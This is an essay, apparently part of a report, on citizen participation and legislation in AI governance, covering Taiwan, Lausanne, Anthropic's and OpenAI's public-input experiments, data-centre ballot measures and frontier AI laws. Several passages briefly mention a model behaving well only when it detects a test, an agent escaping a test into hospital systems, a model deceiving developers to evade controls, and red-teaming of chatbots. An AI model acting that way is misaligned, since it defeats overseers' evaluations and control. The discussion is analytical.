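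### The assembly on online fraud in 2024

By early 2024, fraudsters were filling social media in Taiwan with fake videos of well-known people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, giving investment advice. Tang, by then the digital minister, held an online citizens' assembly on the problem that March. Tang described the assembly in a talk in May 2026.

The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received thousands of replies. From the respondents it selected 447 people who, as a group, matched the population in gender, education, occupation and place of residence. This corrects some of the bias of an open survey like the one on Uber, but people who answer such a message may still care more about the subject than those who don't.

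The participants met by video in 44 groups of about ten. Software summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak. Each group could put forward only ideas that all its members could live with. Tang highlights three proposals:

- Platforms should label every advertisement as a possible scam until somebody signs it digitally and takes responsibility for it.
- If a platform shows an unsigned advertisement and a user loses money to it, the platform should be liable for the loss.
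- If a foreign platform ignores these rules, Taiwan should slow its video traffic by 1 percent for each day that it does so.

More than 85 percent of participants supported the package, and Tang says the rest could live with it. The figure is high partly because the groups had already removed anything that a member could not accept.

The government published draft laws in May, and parliament passed them in July. The new anti-fraud act made large platforms verify their advertisers and share liability for some losses. The assembly may not have caused the law, since fraud was already a prominent problem with many angry victims, and few politicians would have wanted to defend the advertisements. The assembly probably had more influence on how far the government was willing to go against foreign platforms.

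Tang's claims about the results are difficult to reconcile. In a February interview published in *Democratization* (Tang 2026), Tang said there are "just no deepfake ads anymore" on Taiwanese social media. In the May talk, Tang cited official sources for a fall of more than 94 percent in deepfake investment scams during 2025. Even if that figure is right, it does not show how much of the fall was due to the law rather than to police work or the platforms' own decisions. Fraudsters may also have moved to private messages, so an outside evaluation would need to look at total fraud losses as well as the number of advertisements.

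Tang left the digital ministry in 2024 and says that participation on Join has grown since. The ministry had begun running consultations on AI in 2023 and hoped they would inform a general law on AI. Parliament passed that law in December 2025. California has adopted similar methods to ask residents about AI's effects on work.

### Can civic hackers help with AI alignment?

The successful projects had a limited task and users who knew the problem firsthand. Taxi passengers had opinions about insurance, and retired people had lost savings to scammers impersonating Jensen Huang. People could also see within months whether anything had changed. When masks ran short in early 2020, Taiwanese volunteers used government data to build an app showing where to find them, and anyone could check its accuracy by going to a shop. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward politicians for visible benefits,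 which projects like these also provide.

AI alignment has none of these advantages. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its users have no bad experience to report. A Polis survey could show that people of all political views want AI systems to obey their operators, but not how to build such systems. Similarly, a public vote on whether the encryption scheme SIKE was secure would have provided no useful evidence about its security.

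Taiwan's wording can obscure this. The Ministry of Digital Affairs called its consultations "Alignment Assemblies", and its *Alignment Assemblies* describes collaborating to "resolve the alignment problem of AI". The ministry means keeping AI consistent with the public's interests, which is mainly a question of what people want AI to do, not of how to make it do so reliably. Tang says that in Taiwan "we do not talk about future extinction risk" but about the fraud people are experiencing now.

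Volunteers have nevertheless contributed to the technical work. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Its members built a free program that researchers and companies widely use to run standard tests on language models. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models saved at many stages of training so that outsiders could study how a model's behaviour develops. TransformerLens, another free tool with volunteer contributors, lets researchers inspect and change the calculations inside a model. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave.

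The conference is the closest of these to civic hacking, because people without special training could take part. EleutherAI and TransformerLens depended on skilled programmers and were not trying to improve a public service, so they belong more to the open-source tradition. They have made alignment research cheaper and opened it to people outside the large companies. None of these efforts has produced a method for aligning systems more capable than their overseers, or a test that such a system could not recognise as a test.

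## Asking citizens what AI should do

Governments and companies can also ask people directly what they want from AI. Since 2023, several governments have invited comments on AI policy, a Swiss university has brought 40 residents together to draft proposals, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave. Many of these people had clear views even though few were AI experts, but participants had little control over what happened to their answers.

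### Open consultations

In an open consultation, a government publishes a plan or a list of questions, and anyone can reply before a deadline. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States did this. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia about a draft plan for adopting AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

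| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for | Two months in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 | Five weeks in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| What officials did next | Published a reply that linked some comments to measures | Published the final plan six days later, with the same structure | Published a report without showing how the comments had shaped it |

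Colombia's ministry released its draft only two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the call for comments. One respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry later told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but no change in the final plan is marked as coming from a comment. That is a stronger reason to doubt the ministry's account than the speed of the review, since staff could have read 73 replies in six days.

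The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns", but he did not say what they were. Aaronson and Moreno think the respondents were mostly insiders with a stake in the subject. That is hard to confirm, because 81 of the 241 individuals gave no name.

Australia made more effort. Besides taking written comments, officials held a town hall and eleven roundtables, with a total attendance of 549. A scandal over an automated system that had unlawfully claimed back welfare payments was in the news at the time and may have increased interest. In its January 2024 reply, the government attributed the creation of a temporary expert group on AI safeguards to requests in the submissions. Aaronson and Moreno do not call any of the three governments responsive,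 because none really changed its policy. This seems a little harsh on Australia, though the expert group's work ended in September 2024 and ministers may have wanted such a group anyway.

Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32 percent of people thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

A low number of replies would matter less if one good reply could settle the question. In NIST's encryption contest, two outsiders eliminated SIKE because anyone could run their attack and confirm that it worked. A comment on AI policy can't be proved right in this way, so officials can acknowledge it without changing their plans.

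The United Nations received more replies, 1,534 in all, when it consulted on AI for its Global Dialogue. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that Charbel-Raphaël searched the submissions and found the word "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. More than 200 called for "red lines", meaning things that AI developers or systems must never do.

Word counts are a crude measure of what people fear, because people can describe an AI system escaping human control in many ways. The looser count found that about 7 percent of submissions raised loss of control, including ones from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute. Charbel-Raphaël replied that loss of control is not the same as extinction. He counted only about nine submissions that described human extinction, disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence.

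People responding to a consultation say what they think it wise to tell officials, which may differ from what worries them most. Even a careful reading can't recover what they left out. Charbel-Raphaël describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for red lines, but the submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its drafters feared that officials might dismiss all of it if it named a risk they did not believe in. His organisation declined to sign.

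### Four days in Lausanne

A lottery can reach people who would never answer a government notice. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out how the organisers chose the members:

1. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country.
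2. Each address received a letter with an invitation to complete a survey, and 734 people did so.
3. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days.
4. A weighted lottery picked 40 of the volunteers, with the odds adjusted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. Graduates made up 44 percent of those who answered the survey, 49 percent of the volunteers and 38 percent of the assembly. The weighting could not correct for differences between the 734 and the nine in ten people who never replied. The organisers suspect that some of those who didn't reply felt they knew too little about AI.

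On the first weekend, the members heard from an EPFL professor, two members of parliament and a technology policy specialist, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five issues and wrote proposals for each, voting where they could not agree. The organisers count 20 proposals, although the English translation lists 19. Their proposals included a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more money for sports clubs and theatre so that people keep meeting in person.

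In the survey, 63 percent of respondents said they were worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the proposals addresses that worry directly. Four might help indirectly: those for the federal office, more research, research funding, and an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers meet ethical standards. The members came closest in the preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", where they called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own, but they did not turn this into a proposal.

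The assembly gave more attention to work than to uncontrolled or dangerous AI, although survey respondents had ranked protecting workers lower. It made work one of its five issues and wrote four proposals on it. Asked what Swiss AI policy should put first, respondents gave 21 percent of their choices to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9 percent to protecting workers. Job losses worried 59 percent of respondents, compared with 81 percent for malicious use of AI and 77 percent for faked content.

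The members may have found it easier to write proposals about jobs because they already knew some remedies, such as retraining and unemployment insurance, but knew of no comparable way to keep an AI system under control. The speakers may also have influenced the proposals. EPFL's summary of the main talk lists the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and Swiss projects, but not loss of control. The 40 members were also a different group from the 734 respondents and may have had different worries. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

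EPFL develops AI and hosted the event, and one proposal names it among the institutions that should receive lasting research funding. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they did not feel pushed, but they could not easily have known which topics the speakers had left out.

The organisers offer the proposals as a "working basis" for debate and do not mention any authority promising to respond. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was in a much stronger position because it reported to a city council that had to vote on the matter.

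### A constitution written by the public

An AI company can put public opinion to use faster than a parliament can, because it trains the model. Anthropic uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which a list of written principles replaces many of the ratings that companies otherwise collect from paid workers. Its main stage works roughly as follows:

1. People write principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
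2. A model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a model judges which of them fits a principle better.
3. Training uses many such judgements to adjust the model's weights, so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and dispute a list like this much more easily than the private choices of thousands of raters. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project let the public write one, inviting Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

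*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, the software used in Taiwan's Uber consultation, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

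Before anyone counted the votes, moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275 statements. They also removed some reasonable wishes because of technical limits. One was "The AI should report illegal activity", which they removed because no list of principles could give the model a way to contact the police.

The researchers ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score. The software had found two groups of voters, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, which it could reach with 85 percent support in both groups (0.85 × 0.85). The researchers chose this threshold to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, rather than because it represented enough agreement. A list of similar length was less likely to disrupt the training.

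*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers the objection by giving a small group a near-veto. But a small group cannot get a principle adopted without the larger group's support, so the list may omit needs that only a few people have. The public constitution did include one such need, for answers that suit people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically mention.

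About half the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and more often described good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's tended to describe bad behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both had the same data, settings and number of training steps. The results were close in most respects:

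- On a broad knowledge test, the public model scored 72.3 percent and the standard model 72.4. On school mathematics they scored 85.6 and 85.2.
- People who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.
- The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.
- On political survey questions, the public model's answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the whole political spectrum.

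Huang and colleagues think the public model's seemingly odd political result arose because it declined political questions more often, as participants had asked for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they would. The public model was more forthcoming on questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

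These tests do not show how well either model obeyed its constitution. Huang and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this. They found that the public model tended to agree with the public's principles when presented with them, but this does not show that the model followed them.

The public contributed only to the first of the three steps, the list of principles. The other two, in which a model applied the principles and training changed the weights, used methods that Anthropic's researchers had developed earlier. A better list doesn't make those methods more reliable. A model could learn to follow its principles only when it notices it is being tested, and it could do this as easily with a public constitution as with a company's.

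Anthropic later added only one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### What OpenAI did with the answers

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model used it to rank the same answers, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

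The 80 percent figure probably overstates agreement with the Model Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and admits that this likely influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the document itself.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed rule changes. In one method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and in another, a model did so. Staff reviewed the drafts and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. It did not accept proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups.

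OpenAI had reasons for saying no. Participants had judged each answer by itself, without considering what might happen if somebody produced a million tailored political messages. But the company never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it alone decided which objections were good enough. It was also less willing to change higher-priority rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others.

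*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release, made it easier to see why people preferred one answer to another. It included about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for judging answers to 986 prompts, along with a shorter version that had up to four compatible criteria per prompt. To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 prompts. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60 percent of comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75 percent of the time.

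In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The short version includes neither preference. Its instructions are to warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, describe the advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. The list is sensible, but it doesn't show readers that participants disagreed about the tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, so they also released the full one.

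OpenAI has not said that these criteria bind its models. It presents them as the participants' views and as a research tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

### Dividing values from technique

These exercises all ask the public about values and leave the engineering to specialists. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August, defends a version of that division. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a hospital's computers. Xiyue's argument would divide the work like this:

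- **Before the accident**, an assembly decides what society values and how much risk it will accept. It also sets limits on what officials may do in an emergency, such as whether they can shut down a service that other people depend on.
- **During the accident**, specialists find out what went wrong. An assembly would be too slow and lack the knowledge, and the details might help someone repeat the attack.
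- **Also during the accident**, officials choose a response within the limits that the assembly set.
- **Afterwards**, an assembly reviews whether the company and the officials acted legitimately.

This is more useful than asking whether citizens should "govern AI", because it matches each task to the time and knowledge it needs. It also gives an assembly some influence over emergencies without requiring 40 people to meet during one.

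Technical work is full of decisions about values. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify such decisions at every stage of developing an AI system. Someone has to decide whether to build the system, which data to collect, whose labels to trust when they conflict, what kind of model to use, and what the training should reward. The choice of model, for instance, affects how well people can explain the system's decisions and how much energy it uses.

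The reward is a good example because its formula can hide the decision. Developers often combine several aims into one score, R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where each r is the score for one aim and each w is its weight. Suppose helpfulness and safety each have a weight of 1. An answer that scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety gets 12, and beats one that scores 6 and 5, which gets 11. If developers instead rejected any answer that scored below 4 for safety, the second answer would win. Neither rule is a technical mistake. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding scores lets a high mark for usefulness hide a serious violation, and that averaging over people hides minority views in the same way.

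OpenAI's researchers made a similar choice themselves when they decided how much a majority should count. In the full version of their criteria, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If two criteria have the same average, one with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater.

So Xiyue's division can work only if citizens also help decide how engineers apply their principles. The process that set America's rules for allocating donated kidneys came to involve the public in this way, as Farrell and Han (2025) recount in *AI and Democratic Publics*, drawing on a book by David Robinson. The algorithm gave weight to factors such as age and medical history, and those weights could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families. It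 took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

The patients had to understand how each weight would affect people like themselves, which specialists could estimate for them, but they did not have to write the software. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a similar approach to choosing a model. They accept that the details are usually too specialised for the public to decide directly, but say people can still choose which properties they want or let an organisation with the right expertise represent them.

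Discussing values cannot settle whether a model pursues the goal its developers gave it, because people who agree completely about the goal can still be wrong about the model. Citizens can help decide how much evidence to require. Cambridge could enforce its rule on weakened bacteria because a laboratory could count how many survived. An assembly on AI could similarly ban the release of any model with more than a one in a million chance of escaping human control. But nobody has a test that measures that chance, so the rule would either stop every release or depend on the company's own guess.

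Reviewing an accident afterwards has the same weakness. An assembly can judge whether a company broke its promises only after someone has worked out what the model did and why, and the people best able to do that may work for the company. A review is also useful only if the accident was small enough for people to recover and apply what they learned.

### Who has the power to ignore the answer

Farrell and Han object more broadly to citizens' assemblies and similar exercises. They think enthusiasm for random selection and calm discussion comes from a wish for democracy without politics. In their view, people form their opinions in churches, unions, parties and movements, and these groups make compromises last because they expect to meet again, whereas members of an assembly go home after a few weekends. Their example of a lasting group is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches,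 Islamic centres and 500 childcare centres. It helped pass a large package of social laws in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell applies the argument to AI companies. When OpenAI called for experiments in democratic decision-making in 2023, it suggested questions such as when an AI system should criticise public figures. It did not ask who should decide whether to release a new model, or who should get the money. The results would not bind the company, which could ignore any it found inconvenient. Farrell believes many of the people running these projects are sincere, but he notes that nobody authorised the participants to speak for the public and that they answer to nobody.

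This criticism applies to most of these cases. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept. EPFL's assembly had no group behind it that could punish a minister for ignoring its proposals. Taiwan's assembly on fraud is a partial exception because a law soon followed, though the assembly may not have caused it.

Xiyue also disagrees with Farrell and Han about France. Xiyue praises the French climate convention for turning an emissions target into detailed proposals, while Farrell and Han say that President Macron's assemblies seem to have failed to reduce discontent with democracy. Both could be right, since an assembly can write good proposals without making the public less discontented.

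Organised interests are not an obvious improvement, though, because some are much better organised than others. Charbel-Raphaël cites a count of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A lottery at least gives seats to people no lobbyist chose. A panel chosen this way would probably have most influence if it fed into a decision that organised groups were already fighting over, as the Cambridge board did.

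The people at risk from misaligned AI are hard to organise. Kidney patients knew they were affected and what they stood to lose, so they could organise and attend meetings for ten years. A misaligned AI system might harm almost anyone, and most people at risk have no reason yet to think of themselves as a group.

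## What voters and lawmakers have decided about AI

The citizens' assembly in Lausanne could only advise, but voters can sometimes make law themselves. On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, people in ten states voted on local measures about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. None of the measures dealt with catastrophic risks from AI models. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on those risks, mostly with little public attention.

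### The data centre votes of November 2026

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and the rest were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. In *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*, Thornton and Ford cite a consultancy's higher count of at least 45.

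Voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. Fewer than half of the measures were bans, and one town sided with the developers. A headline on The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) incorrectly stated that all ten states had voted to ban data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, gives a breakdown from the election website Ballotpedia that includes five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Other measures changed zoning rules or required a public vote on large projects.

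Some votes had no legal force. In an advisory poll, at least 74 percent of voters in each of four townships in Madison County, Illinois, opposed data centres. The resident who led the petition had wanted a moratorium, but advisers told her that a non-binding question would pass more easily (Grawitch, *Voters in Madison County say they don't want future data center development*).

WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Trenton banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, with 80 percent in favour, and that Hubbard banned all data centres. Wilmington voters reversed the rezoning of four parcels of land in four separate votes. In Grove City, 54.6 percent voted to require a citywide vote on any development above certain limits on land, power or water. Piqua voters removed three city commissioners, and Urbana voters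 removed their mayor.

The main argument for restrictions was the cost of electricity. Residents also complained about noise, pollution, water use and officials who had kept projects quiet. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Black organisers also complained that companies tend to put data centres in communities of colour, which bear the pollution while others get most of the benefit. On the other side, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce pointed to jobs, tax revenue and a study by its research foundation that put investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030.

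A limit of 25 megawatts was the most common kind of cap. It is easy to state, but critics quoted by National Law Review say that it has no clear technical basis and can be hard to measure. If an AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 25 megawatts can run about 12,500 chips, which is enough for an ordinary data centre but far too few for the largest training runs.

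The votes will probably not slow AI much. Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction, and most of those with permits will go ahead. Developers can also look for towns without restrictions. Owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents.

### Janesville and Harwood

Janesville, Wisconsin, has an empty site of about 250 acres where General Motors once built cars. In 2025 the city began working with a developer on a plan for a data centre there. Residents who felt shut out collected signatures for a measure that would require a public vote on any project at the site costing more than $450 million.

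Janesville's council let its agreement with the data centre developer expire in June and passed a 12-month moratorium in September, so there was no project left to stop by election day. Voters still passed the measure by 16,779 votes to 9,932, according to PJ Media's *GM Left Janesville, but Voters Want a Say in What Comes Next* (2026). The measure also applies to factories, so these voters were asking for control over big decisions as well as objecting to data centres.

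Business groups had warned that the extra vote would drive investors away from a site that already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. Schulz (2026), in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, quotes a Milwaukee business association saying that almost no American community requires a referendum on land development. The worry is reasonable, since a developer would have to spend money on a plan that voters might reject, but nobody will know how serious the problem is until someone proposes a large project.

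Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, was the exception. Residents learned in September 2025 that Applied Digital planned a huge data centre there, and construction began less than a month later. A local group needed 40 signatures to put a measure on the ballot and collected 91 in three days. The measure would have required large projects to go through an independent technical review and a public hearing, and the city to justify its approval in writing. Voters rejected it by 325 votes to 105.

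Harwood's voters had reasons other than enthusiasm for data centres to reject the measure. It would not have affected the data centre already under construction. The mayor said that the reviews would cost too much for such a small city, and the regional chamber of commerce campaigned against them. A councilman feared that Applied Digital might respond by taking its site out of the city, which would then lose the tax revenue. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, said the official description on the ballot was so unfavourable that "even I would've voted no". Most of the other towns were trying to prevent something, whereas Harwood already had the data centre and stood to lose money.

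### How much voters worry about AI

In Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 70 percent in February 2026. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School Poll, called this the biggest shift on any issue in the poll's 14 years, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington Passes Referendum On Data Center Deals* (2026). By October 2026 the share was 74 percent.

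*Wisconsin voters hate data centers* (WXPR, 2026) reports that only about 5 percent of Wisconsin voters called data centres their top issue. Voters there cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy. In a national NBC News exit poll cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 percent said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The two polls are compatible because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Data centres are also partly a cost-of-living issue. In a June poll cited by KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026), 77 percent of Americans were concerned that data centres would raise electricity costs.

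Many people also worry about AI itself. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 survey, every demographic group was less concerned about extinction than about other AI risks, such as job losses and cyberattacks. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes the gap in concern between catastrophic and nearer risks as modest. It also notes that few people name AI when pollsters ask which political issues matter most, although this is changing fast.

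### Did voters choose the concrete issue?

Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the ballot measures, according to Mother Jones. People worked for months to get a vote on electricity bills and noise, but there was no comparable local campaign about AI systems escaping human control.

But a town can do little about that risk. It can refuse to rezone a field or to grant a tax break, but it cannot make a company in San Francisco test its models. None of the 41 measures let voters choose between a cap on megawatts and a policy such as mandatory safety tests for AI. The survey before the Lausanne assembly included both kinds of concern, and respondents put uncontrolled or dangerous AI ahead of protecting workers. However, respondents give up nothing by naming a priority in a survey, and Swiss respondents may differ from voters in Ohio.

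Some voters probably opposed data centres because of broader concerns about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their livelihoods to AI. He has an interest in that interpretation, and the ballots can't confirm it, because a vote against a data centre doesn't show whether the voter fears AI or a higher electricity bill.

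People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether to join forces with the opponents of data centres. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger groups. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such an alliance would end up dropping extinction risk from its demands. The November results give both some support, because the coalition was large enough to win almost everywhere but mostly won limits on data centres.

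Those limits resemble attempts to buy time, but a ban in Trenton only moves a project elsewhere, whereas Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would restrict computing power everywhere.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature tried to regulate the dangers of AI directly with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have forbidden developers to release any very large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and undergo a yearly outside audit.

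Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and so could give the public a false sense of security. Another weakness was that there was no agreed way to tell which risks were unreasonable, so a developer would have had to guess, and a court might have had to decide after a disaster.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to do the following:

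1. Write a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they will do about it and how they protect the model from theft. The framework also has to cover models that only the company's own staff use.
2. Publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.
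3. Publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside testers.
4. Report serious safety incidents to the state. These include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.
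5. Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish those who do.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

### Rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature replace much of it with rules similar to California's.

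The EU's AI Act applies to more models, because its threshold for "systemic risk" is ten times lower. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Providers who sign it promise to write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
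|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for most first reports under the Code |
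| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two state laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it also requires large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

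### Companies write their own rules

All three state laws let a developer decide what counts as safe enough, then require it to follow its own written standards. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that scores above 50 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge until outside experts have failed to get past its safeguards. If it skips that check and releases a model that scores 60 percent, California can fine it. But if the company had set its limit at 90 percent, or had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the same release might have been legal.

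Legislators had reasons beyond pleasing the industry for choosing this design. A law ordering companies to build aligned models would need a test of alignment that a court could apply, and no such test exists. Bills in California and New York included a clause requiring someone to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, but it did not survive in either state. Regulators are left to check whether companies keep their promises, which requires much less understanding of AI.

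The EU leaves less to the companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, order its provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But EU officials, like an auditor in Illinois, would have to rely on existing tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

### Are disclosure laws for show?

The 2019 sceptic would probably say that such laws create only an appearance of safety. The size of California's fines lends some support to this view. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California, or 0.002 percent of revenue, compared with $1.5 billion in the EU, or 3 percent. The laws may also encourage companies to be vague, since a company that promises little is unlikely to break its promises.

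Defenders reply that a state cannot write a good standard for something it knows little about, and that it learns through disclosure. Some history supports this. The Vienna Convention committed countries to little more than ozone research, and limits on CFCs followed within about two and a half years. Derivatives regulators, by contrast, did not collect the information that Brooksley Born had asked about, and the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management surprised them. But ozone researchers already knew what they needed to measure, and collecting safety frameworks will not by itself show anyone how to measure alignment.

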